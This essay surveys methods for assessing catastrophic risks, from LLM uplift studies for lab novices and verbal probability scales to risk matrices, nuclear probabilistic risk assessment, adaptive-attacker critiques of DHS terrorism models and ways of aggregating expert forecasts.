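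A reanalysis suggests that the newer models would have helped more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, which began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. In their last attempt, only 29 participants used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The original coding had counted 56 of 60 as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. Twelve participants completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) that had made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

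Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The reanalysis is useful triangulation because it uses separate records to check one explanation for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results, but it isn't a new trial. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, and nobody tested the newer models' advice in the laboratory. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that inexperience is weak protection, but it comes from the same organisation, SecureBio, and shares an author with the reanalysis, so it should not count as wholly separate confirmation.

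Some later systems may let novices avoid some of the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI model wrote scripts that directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. A trial of how well beginners pipette may measure the wrong obstacle for an attacker with access to such equipment.

### Well argued, but hardly tested

There seems to be no experiment that compares the accuracy of analysts who triangulate with that of analysts who don't. Advocates of triangulation in epidemiology support it with worked examples, such as the effect of alcohol on dementia. The arithmetic of independent evidence is sound, and the gain from averaging several analysts' judgements shows that errors can cancel in practice, but neither shows that people who follow the steps of triangulation reach correct conclusions more often. The disappointing results from tests of analysis of competing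 hypotheses (ACH) are a reason to test triangulation directly.

The most serious objection to triangulation is that analysts can weigh conflicting evidence to suit what they already believe. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people thought the novice trial confirmed that laboratory skill is the real barrier, while others concluded that the models weren't good enough yet.

Suppose two analysts both start at odds of 1 to 9 that a new model would materially help a beginner. One thinks the benchmark scores triple the odds and the trial is nearly irrelevant, so she multiplies the odds by 3 and then by 0.9, which gives a probability of 23%. The other distrusts benchmarks and takes the trial seriously, so he multiplies by 1.2 and then by 0.3, which gives 4%. Both can say they triangulated from the same evidence.

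Analysts may still disagree about how much weight each line of evidence deserves, but writing the weights down before the results arrive makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome trial afterwards as badly designed. METR found forecasts registered before the novice trial very useful for interpreting it. Analysts also need to check that the lines of evidence measure the same thing. The 4.16-fold gain on computer tasks concerns correct answers, while the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory concerns completed laboratory work, and a person planning an attack would need both. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such figures directly, so analysts should not treat them as upper and lower limits on a single value.

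## What is lost when probabilities are put into words or bands

Analysts usually report their judgments to people who will act on them without seeing most of the evidence. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the general who wrote the report expected readers to understand "not too good". Kennedy thought the phrase meant favourable odds, and he approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion. If he had been given the 30% estimate, he might still have approved the plan, but he would have known that his advisers expected it to fail.

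### Seven terms for probability

American intelligence agencies now use a fixed vocabulary to prevent such misunderstandings. It appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
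| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale the Joint Chiefs would have had to call success "unlikely". But the table only helps if readers interpret the terms as ODNI does. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built vocabularies from evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these better than the official vocabularies of American intelligence, British defence intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

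### Confidence describes the evidence

Many intelligence judgements also carry a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which describes how good a basis the analyst has for the judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use a shuffled pack of cards to explain how confidence differs from probability. Anyone can say with complete confidence that the chance of drawing a black card is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen. A political analyst might also give a candidate a one-in-two chance, either because a rigorous study shows a tied race or because she hasn't looked into it.

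Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. The last matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. For example, a laboratory trial due in two months that could raise a risk estimate from 1% to 10% is a reason to delay a decision.

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But the CIA couldn't find the other facilities that such a programme would need, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and that was hard to claim with low confidence.

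Intelligence staff disagree about whether Hayden's combination makes sense. A paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as an example of nonsense. The combination does make sense if confidence means how much evidence there is about the particular case, but not if it means how settled the probability is. NIU found that the original Directive 203 never defined the confidence levels, that agencies adopted different criteria, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2015 version forbids analysts to put a probability term and a confidence level in the same sentence, but the confusion continued.

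Some reports give only a confidence level. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin tried to help Donald Trump win the American election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that the key judgements contained none of the seven probability terms, so readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable, or equally probable but supported by weaker evidence. With a novel threat the evidence is nearly always thin, so honest assessors will often report low confidence. A reader who mistakes this for a low probability will take the lack of evidence to mean that the threat is small.

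### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much such scales reduce accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from the tournament run by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores.

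The study used two bands to represent phrases such as "we assess that", which tell the reader only that a claim is probably true. It used three equal bands to represent confidence levels treated as probabilities. It tested two sets of seven bands, the ODNI scale and one with equal widths. When rounded to the midpoint of its band, a forecast of 70% becomes 75% with two bands, 83% with three, 64% with seven equal bands and 67.5% on the ODNI scale.

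The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on the median question, with the average in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

| Forecasters | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.5%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 9.9% (15.0%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% (0.8%) | 2.4% (3.3%) | 11.0% (17.8%) | 30.1% (48.6%) |
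| Superforecasters | 1.7% (6.1%) | 10.2% (40.4%) | 54.7% (236.1%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |
| Everyone | 0.9% (0.7%) | 1.2% (1.9%) | 7.3% (11.8%) | 22.1% (31.4%) |

The averages for superforecasters overstate the accuracy lost to rounding, because their scores were often close to zero before rounding. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, which is fifty times as high but still very good. The medians are a better guide, and they show a large loss of accuracy when forecasts are rounded into two or three bands.

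Every scale reduced accuracy, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues emphasise, but ODNI's seven bands reduced it by less than 1% for most people. An agency with ordinary forecasters would gain far more by abandoning "we assess that" than by replacing "likely" with "67%". The best forecasters have more to lose, since superforecasters could on average make reliable use of about 11 bands. Among all forecasters, those with an hour of training in probability could use more bands than those without, but education and numeracy made no clear difference.

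Rounding extreme forecasts had mixed effects. When the researchers used seven equal bands, superforecasters' scores became 32% worse at the median for forecasts in the top and bottom bands, compared with 1% for forecasts near even odds. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5% but made the average 3.4% worse. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident misses more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. Many forecasters had evidently been overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts towards the middle.

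Easy last-minute forecasts don't explain the losses. The researchers set aside 109,240 near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed, split the rest into three equal groups by time horizon, and found similar results in each group. But the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, and the organisers chose questions that would have a clear answer during the tournament, so the study can't show whether people make equally fine distinctions about a catastrophe that might happen in the next twenty years. The participants also never had to choose a word, and doing so might have changed their judgement as well as how they expressed it.

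### One in a hundred and one in a million

The Brier score barely penalizes errors about very small probabilities, as the fifty-year comparison of 1% and 0.1% forecasts showed, so the small losses on the ODNI scale should not reassure anyone assessing catastrophes. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 100, but only 10 if it is one in a million. ODNI's lowest band runs from 1% to 5% and the scale has no term for anything rarer, so an analyst would probably call both risks "remote". A reader who takes "remote" to mean 3% overestimates the smaller risk by a factor of 30,000.

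Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons falls within or below this lowest band. Righetti's two estimates of the yearly risk of a bioterrorist epidemic, with and without help from AI, both translate to "almost no chance", as do most of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected.

An organisation could add bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Assessors would still need a way to choose between them, and intuition is unreliable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports quick survey answers from 1,894 national security officials, mostly about matters of fact. When the officials said that a statement had a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. An official's estimate of "one in a million" therefore deserves little trust unless a calculation or a record of similar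 events supports it.

### How a risk matrix reverses an order

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell carries a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. In the invented example below, a likelihood above 10% a year counts as high, and so does damage above $100 million. A hazard that is high on only one of the two is rated medium, and one that is high on neither is rated low.

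| Hazard | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $5 million | $2 million | Medium |
| B | 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | Low |
| C | 1% | $200 million | $2 million | Medium |

Hazard B has four times the expected loss of either other hazard, but an organisation that followed the ratings would deal with it last, and would do better by choosing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in some cases like this, where the more severe hazards are less frequent. This pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

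The damage may be smaller in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) placed twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in a matrix. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but every infection rated medium carried a larger risk than any rated low. They found a reversal only after adding invented infections that followed the same trend. They recommend keeping the matrix as one input to a decision, which seems reasonable for hazards with a record of past cases.

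However, their "low" rating still covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They could also check the ratings against recorded frequencies, which nobody can do for a novel threat. Severity bands are also a problem for catastrophes, because the top band has no upper limit. Under the criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service, the top band would include both an incident that leads to one death and a pandemic that kills millions.

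### The case for words

Defenders of verbal scales say that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrote that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this is a serious danger, percentages should make decision-makers quicker to act and less willing to wait for more evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

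In the first experiment, 208 of the officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some saw the probabilities in words and others saw percentages, and they rated their support for each action on a seven-point scale. Support was 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other 199 officials read only about the hostage rescue. Percentages reduced their average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The people recruited online also supported action less when they saw percentages.

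These results are strong evidence against the fear that percentages push people into acting. The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious is weaker, since it comes mainly from one scenario. In that scenario, officials in the verbal group read that the rescue was "unlikely" to harm civilians, while the others read that the chance was 35%. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser took 35% from the middle of their own band for "unlikely", but they also cite an earlier review in which people typically interpreted the word as 16%. The officials who saw percentages may therefore have been more cautious because 35% was a higher risk than the verbal group had in mind, although both groups could see where each term stood on the scale.

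The second experiment gave verbal scales better support. Participants judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages, because people who could choose any number gave answers further from 50%. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap, in one case to 6%. The worst assessors accounted for most of the gap, and the better half showed no significant difference between the two formats.

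This fits the tournament results, in which rounding made superforecasters' estimates much less accurate but had little effect on those of untrained forecasters. A verbal scale limits the damage from a poor assessor's extreme numbers, but it also discards information from a good assessor.

Using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence, however. In the larger survey by Friedman, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Training can help people who use percentages. Officials who spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. They would still have done better, scoring 0.25, by answering 50% to every question.

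### Ranges and separate scales

Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). On the ODNI scale, the deputy director's estimate would be "likely" and the others' "unlikely", which sounds like a contradiction. "Roughly even chance" would cover neither estimate, since it runs from 45% to 55%. President Obama could have learned from a range of 40% to 60% both how likely the analysts thought it was and how far they disagreed.

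The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence on five levels, according to how strong the evidence is and how well experts agree. It normally uses likelihood terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of 90% or more, only for findings that already have high confidence. Assessors of a novel threat could also use two scales, but they would seldom have enough confidence to use the likelihood terms. The panel's lowest likelihood band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%, so it gives the same label to a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a million.

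Ranges avoid that problem because their limits can be as small as needed. A range can also be so wide that the assessor is never wrong, so she should say whether it covers her own doubts or the spread of other people's estimates. In standard decision theory, someone who is unsure of a probability averages the values she considers plausible and acts on the result. Supporters of imprecise probabilities object that she may have no good reason to weight those values in any particular way, so they keep the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it.

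Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and its yearly probability lies between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is between $10 million and $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth between $5 million and $50 million a year. The decision-maker should buy it if it costs $3 million a year and refuse it if it costs $60 million, wherever in the range the true probability lies. At $20 million, the right choice depends on the true probability. She can decide by a rule chosen in advance, such as always acting on the highest plausible figure, or pay for research that might narrow the range.

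## Probabilistic risk models and adversaries who adapt

Engineers can often calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened from the failure rates of parts that fail quite often. Power companies have seen very few reactor meltdowns, but they know roughly how often a pump fails to start. Probabilistic risk assessment combines such figures into a probability for the accident. Nuclear engineers developed it into a sophisticated quantitative risk model, and terrorism analysts later applied it to attackers, who can change their plans.

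### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and loses its emergency cooling only if both fail. An engineer writes "loss of cooling" at the top and joins the two pump failures to it with an AND gate, because both must happen. If either failure were enough, she would use an OR gate. If each pump fails to start one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000.

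An event tree runs forwards from an initial event, such as a broken cooling pipe. At each fork the engineer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the pumps started or whether the containment building held. She multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the chance that both pumps then fail is 1 in 10,000, a break followed by the failure of both pumps should happen once in 10 million years. *What Is Missing in Offshore Explosive Ordnance Disposal Risk Assessment?* points out that analysts can also draw the tree without numbers, to see what might follow from an accident.

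These calculations go badly wrong if the failures aren't independent. Suppose that one time in 1,000 a single cause, such as a fire in shared cables, disables both pumps. They then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the accident is about 11 times as frequent as the engineer calculated. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables. The plant lost much of its emergency cooling equipment, and operators had to improvise to keep the reactor core covered with water.

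Later that year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large assessment of this kind. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team analysed two American plants and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They also found that regulators had worried too much about the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, which contributed less to the risk than small leaks, routine disturbances and human error. In 1979, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown after a routine disturbance, when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments.

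The probabilities were more controversial. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low. It concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error. Critics also disliked the summary, which compared the danger from reactors with the danger from meteorites, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of that summary two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

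American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one partial meltdown. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so his estimate may have been right, though one five times as high would fit the record better. Engineers could act on the finding about small leaks without knowing which estimate was correct.

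### When the model may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it, which matters most when the probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is giving the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The theory may be mistaken, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an error in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

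P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument behind the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw then adds one in 10 million to the total risk, a hundred times the model's own estimate. Refining the model until its estimate fell to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because the risk from a possible flaw would remain. If the model's estimate had been 1%, the possible flaw would hardly have mattered.

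Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist at an Oxford conference who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure as an overall probability of disaster.

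The risk may still be low. The floor depends on two numbers that nobody can measure, and it will be very low for someone who thinks the disaster extremely unlikely even if the argument fails. A second argument that rests on different assumptions can also lower it. If two arguments support the one-in-a-billion figure and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor falls to one in 10 billion. For the collider, physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. The same kind of floor applies when an assessor writes "negligible" on the strength of one argument, though her readers can't see it.

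### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted to compare terrorist targets and decide how to protect them. It often used a short formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. The National Research Council traces this kind of calculation to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. If a river has a 1% chance of reaching a dangerous height in any year, the levee has a 20% chance of failing at that height, and the flood would cause $500 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

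In its 2010 review, the Council judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. These models were still imprecise, since even mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. But multiplying the factors made sense, because how often a river rises doesn't depend on the condition of the levee.

Attackers look for neglected defences. Suppose a guard watches a building on half of all nights, and a break-in has a 10% chance of success when he is there and a 90% chance when he isn't. The average vulnerability is 50%, but a patient attacker will wait for an unguarded night and succeed 90% of the time. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the vulnerability term is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies how the attacker decides when to strike.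 Rasmussen warned in 1976 that his reactor study treated failures as basically random, an assumption that was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts.

The National Research Council concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence was inadequate for assessing terrorism risk. It advised DHS to write "risk = f(T, V, C)" instead, which lists the three factors but leaves analysts to work out how they combine in each case. In principle, analysts can still multiply probabilities that reflect how the factors depend on each other, but that doesn't capture how a new defence changes what attackers do.

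### An attacker who does some research

Brown and Cox use an invented example to show how a defender can have correct probabilities and still protect the wrong target. An attacker has the resources for only one attack. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Without defenses, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget between the two, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

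If the attacker can't learn anything more, he will choose B, so the defender should guard B. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if so, he attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise he attacks A, which still has a 30% chance of working.

- Guarding only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

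The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct, but she wrongly treated B as the certain target. There was a 40% chance that the attacker would discover a reason to choose A. The table shows the expected number of deaths for three kinds of attacker under the same assumptions.

| What the attacker can learn | Guard A | Guard B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
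| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (he chooses A if both would) | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can make a robust choice. She lists the sets of probabilities that fit what she knows, finds the highest expected loss for each defence, and picks the defence for which that loss is lowest. Here she would split the budget, because splitting has a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for guarding B and 612,000 for guarding A. But if the attacker can't do any research, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B. The choice also depends on which rows she thought to include.

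She could instead estimate the probability that the attacker can do the research. If only the first two rows are possible, splitting has the lower expected toll when the second is more than 62.5% likely. Brown and Cox concede that analysts can model an attacker's learning this way, using decision trees or game trees. They object to models that ignore learning and assign a fixed probability to each attack.

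But one of their conclusions doesn't follow. They say the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, because he then gives up 28% of the time. However, he attacks successfully the other 72% of the time, compared with 60% when he can't do any research, so more people die even though there are fewer attacks.

Attackers may also learn from the assessment itself. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, which he expects to be well defended, and the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the third, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If he copies whatever they rate most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, even one from a random number generator. Keeping the list secret prevents both problems, but it doesn't help with the research in the main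 example.

### Good records can mislead too

A defender whose probabilities exactly match past frequencies can still make bad decisions. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record of 2,111 attacks, some by elite members of a group and some by ordinary members.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
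| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row, so she concludes that she is about four times as vulnerable to A as to B and strengthens her defences against A. But each kind of attacker is nearly twice as likely to succeed with B. A looked more dangerous only because the elite members usually chose it. If the new defences lead everyone to choose B, attacks will succeed more often than before.

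Her 46% and 11% would be well-calibrated forecasts as long as nothing changed. But she needs to know what will happen after she changes the defences, and she can't learn that from these figures. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers who knew that B worked better had chosen A a thousand times. Perhaps a successful A does more damage, in which case strengthening the defences against A might be right after all.

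### The reply from Ezell and colleagues

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 paper in which Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. Ezell's group argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure. They called expected loss a useful first indicator of risk. In a later letter, Ezell and a co-author added that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack, and that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems.

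Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for information only the attacker has. They add that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The complaint about toy examples also has some merit. The National Research Council found that full game-theory models, which calculate each side's best response to the other, were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

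The two sides also disagreed about experts. Brown and Cox, citing Tetlock's 2005 book, wrote that expert predictions of what foreign leaders and fighters will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. The later forecasting tournament suggests that this claim is too broad, because rounding the best forecasters' percentages made them measurably less accurate. But the people whose actions were being forecast seldom had any reason to read the forecasts and do the opposite.

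Ezell had pointed to the high standards of a US military system for predicting crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation in which very simple models came close to that target, largely by predicting that current conflicts would continue and peaceful countries would stay peaceful. These models therefore missed the start and end of every conflict.

### The bioterrorism model and its critics

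DHS built a very large model of this kind, the Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006, which covered 28 disease agents and toxins. Experts supplied probabilities for each stage of an attack, including the choices terrorists would make. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, objected that the model treated those choices as random events. The reviewers concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the model until it corrected the flaws.

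They suggested several replacements. In a decision tree, the modeller assumes that terrorists choose the option with the most expected damage, instead of assigning a fixed probability to each choice. A larger model has three stages: the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government limits the harm with what it has already bought. For example, it can't distribute anthrax vaccine in the third stage unless it bought some in the first. The National Academies also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and look for weaknesses. This is a cheap way to discover what planners have overlooked, but it isn't a method for dividing a budget between defences.

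In a long rebuttal to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and were able to do. It also said that the proposed models credited attackers with knowledge they don't have. Even the US government, after years of work, couldn't always predict how many people a biological attack would kill, so terrorists could hardly be sure of choosing the deadliest one. A realistic model would have to include the damage they *expected* to cause, and nobody had that information.

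The second point is strong, because a government that always prepares for the most damaging attack may spend heavily on one that no terrorist would think of trying. The reviewers accepted that their three-stage model was very conservative but considered this good management. The first point is weaker. However carefully an analyst thinks about terrorists' aims, a fixed probability stays the same when the defences change, so she would have to estimate it again for each defence under consideration.

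DHS also disputed the review's claim of widespread mathematical errors. It found one mistake, which did not affect the published results because they showed only each agent's share of the total risk. The reviewers had also criticised that format. An official can use shares to compare the risks from different agents, but not to judge whether any of those risks justifies spending a billion dollars.

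The department said experts were divided over the method, and cited a poll and literature review by Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Both men later wrote the 2010 defence with the manager of the bioterrorism model. On the other side, Brown had served on the review committee and helped develop the three-stage model that the committee recommended. Counting these documents therefore overstates the number of independent opinions.

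### What the 2010 review said about qualitative methods

The National Research Council's second review covered the whole Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and found that, except for natural hazards, none of its risk analysis was yet good enough to support decisions. The Council was especially critical of false precision. In one illustration for part of Chicago, better security raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, which DHS presented as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability", though it was unclear what had fallen by 31%. If each figure was uncertain by 20%, the true index could have been higher before the security improvements than after them.

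The reviewers also thought that a long list of speculative attacks could disrupt planning, because each one adds assumptions and uncertainty to the models. They considered exercises to imagine new tactics necessary, but wanted written rules for when a red team's idea should enter a model, for example after a terrorist group gains a new ability. Scenario writers can follow that advice by keeping a long list of possibilities and a much shorter list for detailed analysis.

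The National Research Council wrote that "strict reliance on quantitative models is not always the best approach" and that different decisions need different kinds of analysis. It rejected a single combined score for comparing very different risks, such as terrorism and hurricanes. It said qualitative methods, including structured expert judgement, could compare such risks even if the results were in different units. The council based this advice on weaknesses in the numerical models it had examined and did not test whether qualitative assessments were more accurate.

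Officials who had to use the bioterrorism model gave mixed reports. The health department declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 results. It had received a document without the software or the main data, so its staff couldn't test how different assumptions changed the results. They wanted to identify risks jointly with DHS "in a more qualitative manner", and thought that bringing the key people together to red-team a threat would be more useful than more modelling. According to DHS, other users, including the Defense Department, were satisfied.

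A second tool shows which parts of a terrorism model are reliable. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges and tunnels, used it to rank risks to its property. Experts scored how attractive each site was to terrorists, multiplied the scores by weights and reported the results to three or four significant figures. The National Research Council doubted that anyone could estimate so many factors. But the tool's developers also simulated a bomb blast at one site, and the simulated damage was worse than the authority's engineers had expected. The authority then chose a set of reinforcements that fitted its budget. Once a bomb has gone off, its effects follow physical laws, so engineers can calculate them much as they would for an earthquake.

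The reviewers were more optimistic about numerical models that compare defences instead of threats, especially defences that work against several threats at once. Hospitals that had received federal money to prepare for bioterrorism reported that they could also handle ordinary medical disasters better. A health official can compare the cost of extra beds, laboratories and trained staff without knowing whether the next outbreak will be an attack.

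## Eliciting probabilities from experts and forecasters

The Department of Homeland Security used experts' probability estimates as inputs to its bioterrorism model. An organisation can also skip the model and ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is. Either way, it has to decide whom to ask and what to do when their answers differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Private estimates, discussion and averages

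Most procedures start with private estimates, because if a committee talks first, the first or most senior speaker can pull everyone towards a single figure, and the organiser never learns how much the members disagreed. A Delphi study avoids this by keeping the answers anonymous. In late 2025, 272 experts judged the severity of AI risks over three anonymous rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

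The organiser then combines the answers, usually by averaging them. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 40%, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, but the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16. An averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. It can be worse than the best individual score, as it is here, and averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

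When experts' probabilities are small, the combined estimate can depend heavily on how they are averaged. If three experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 3% and 20%, the mean is 8% and the median is 3%. The mean mostly reflects the highest estimate, while the median would still be 3% if that estimate were 90%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 4%. Statisticians disagree about which to use, so a headline figure for a rare disaster partly depends on the organiser's choice of formula.

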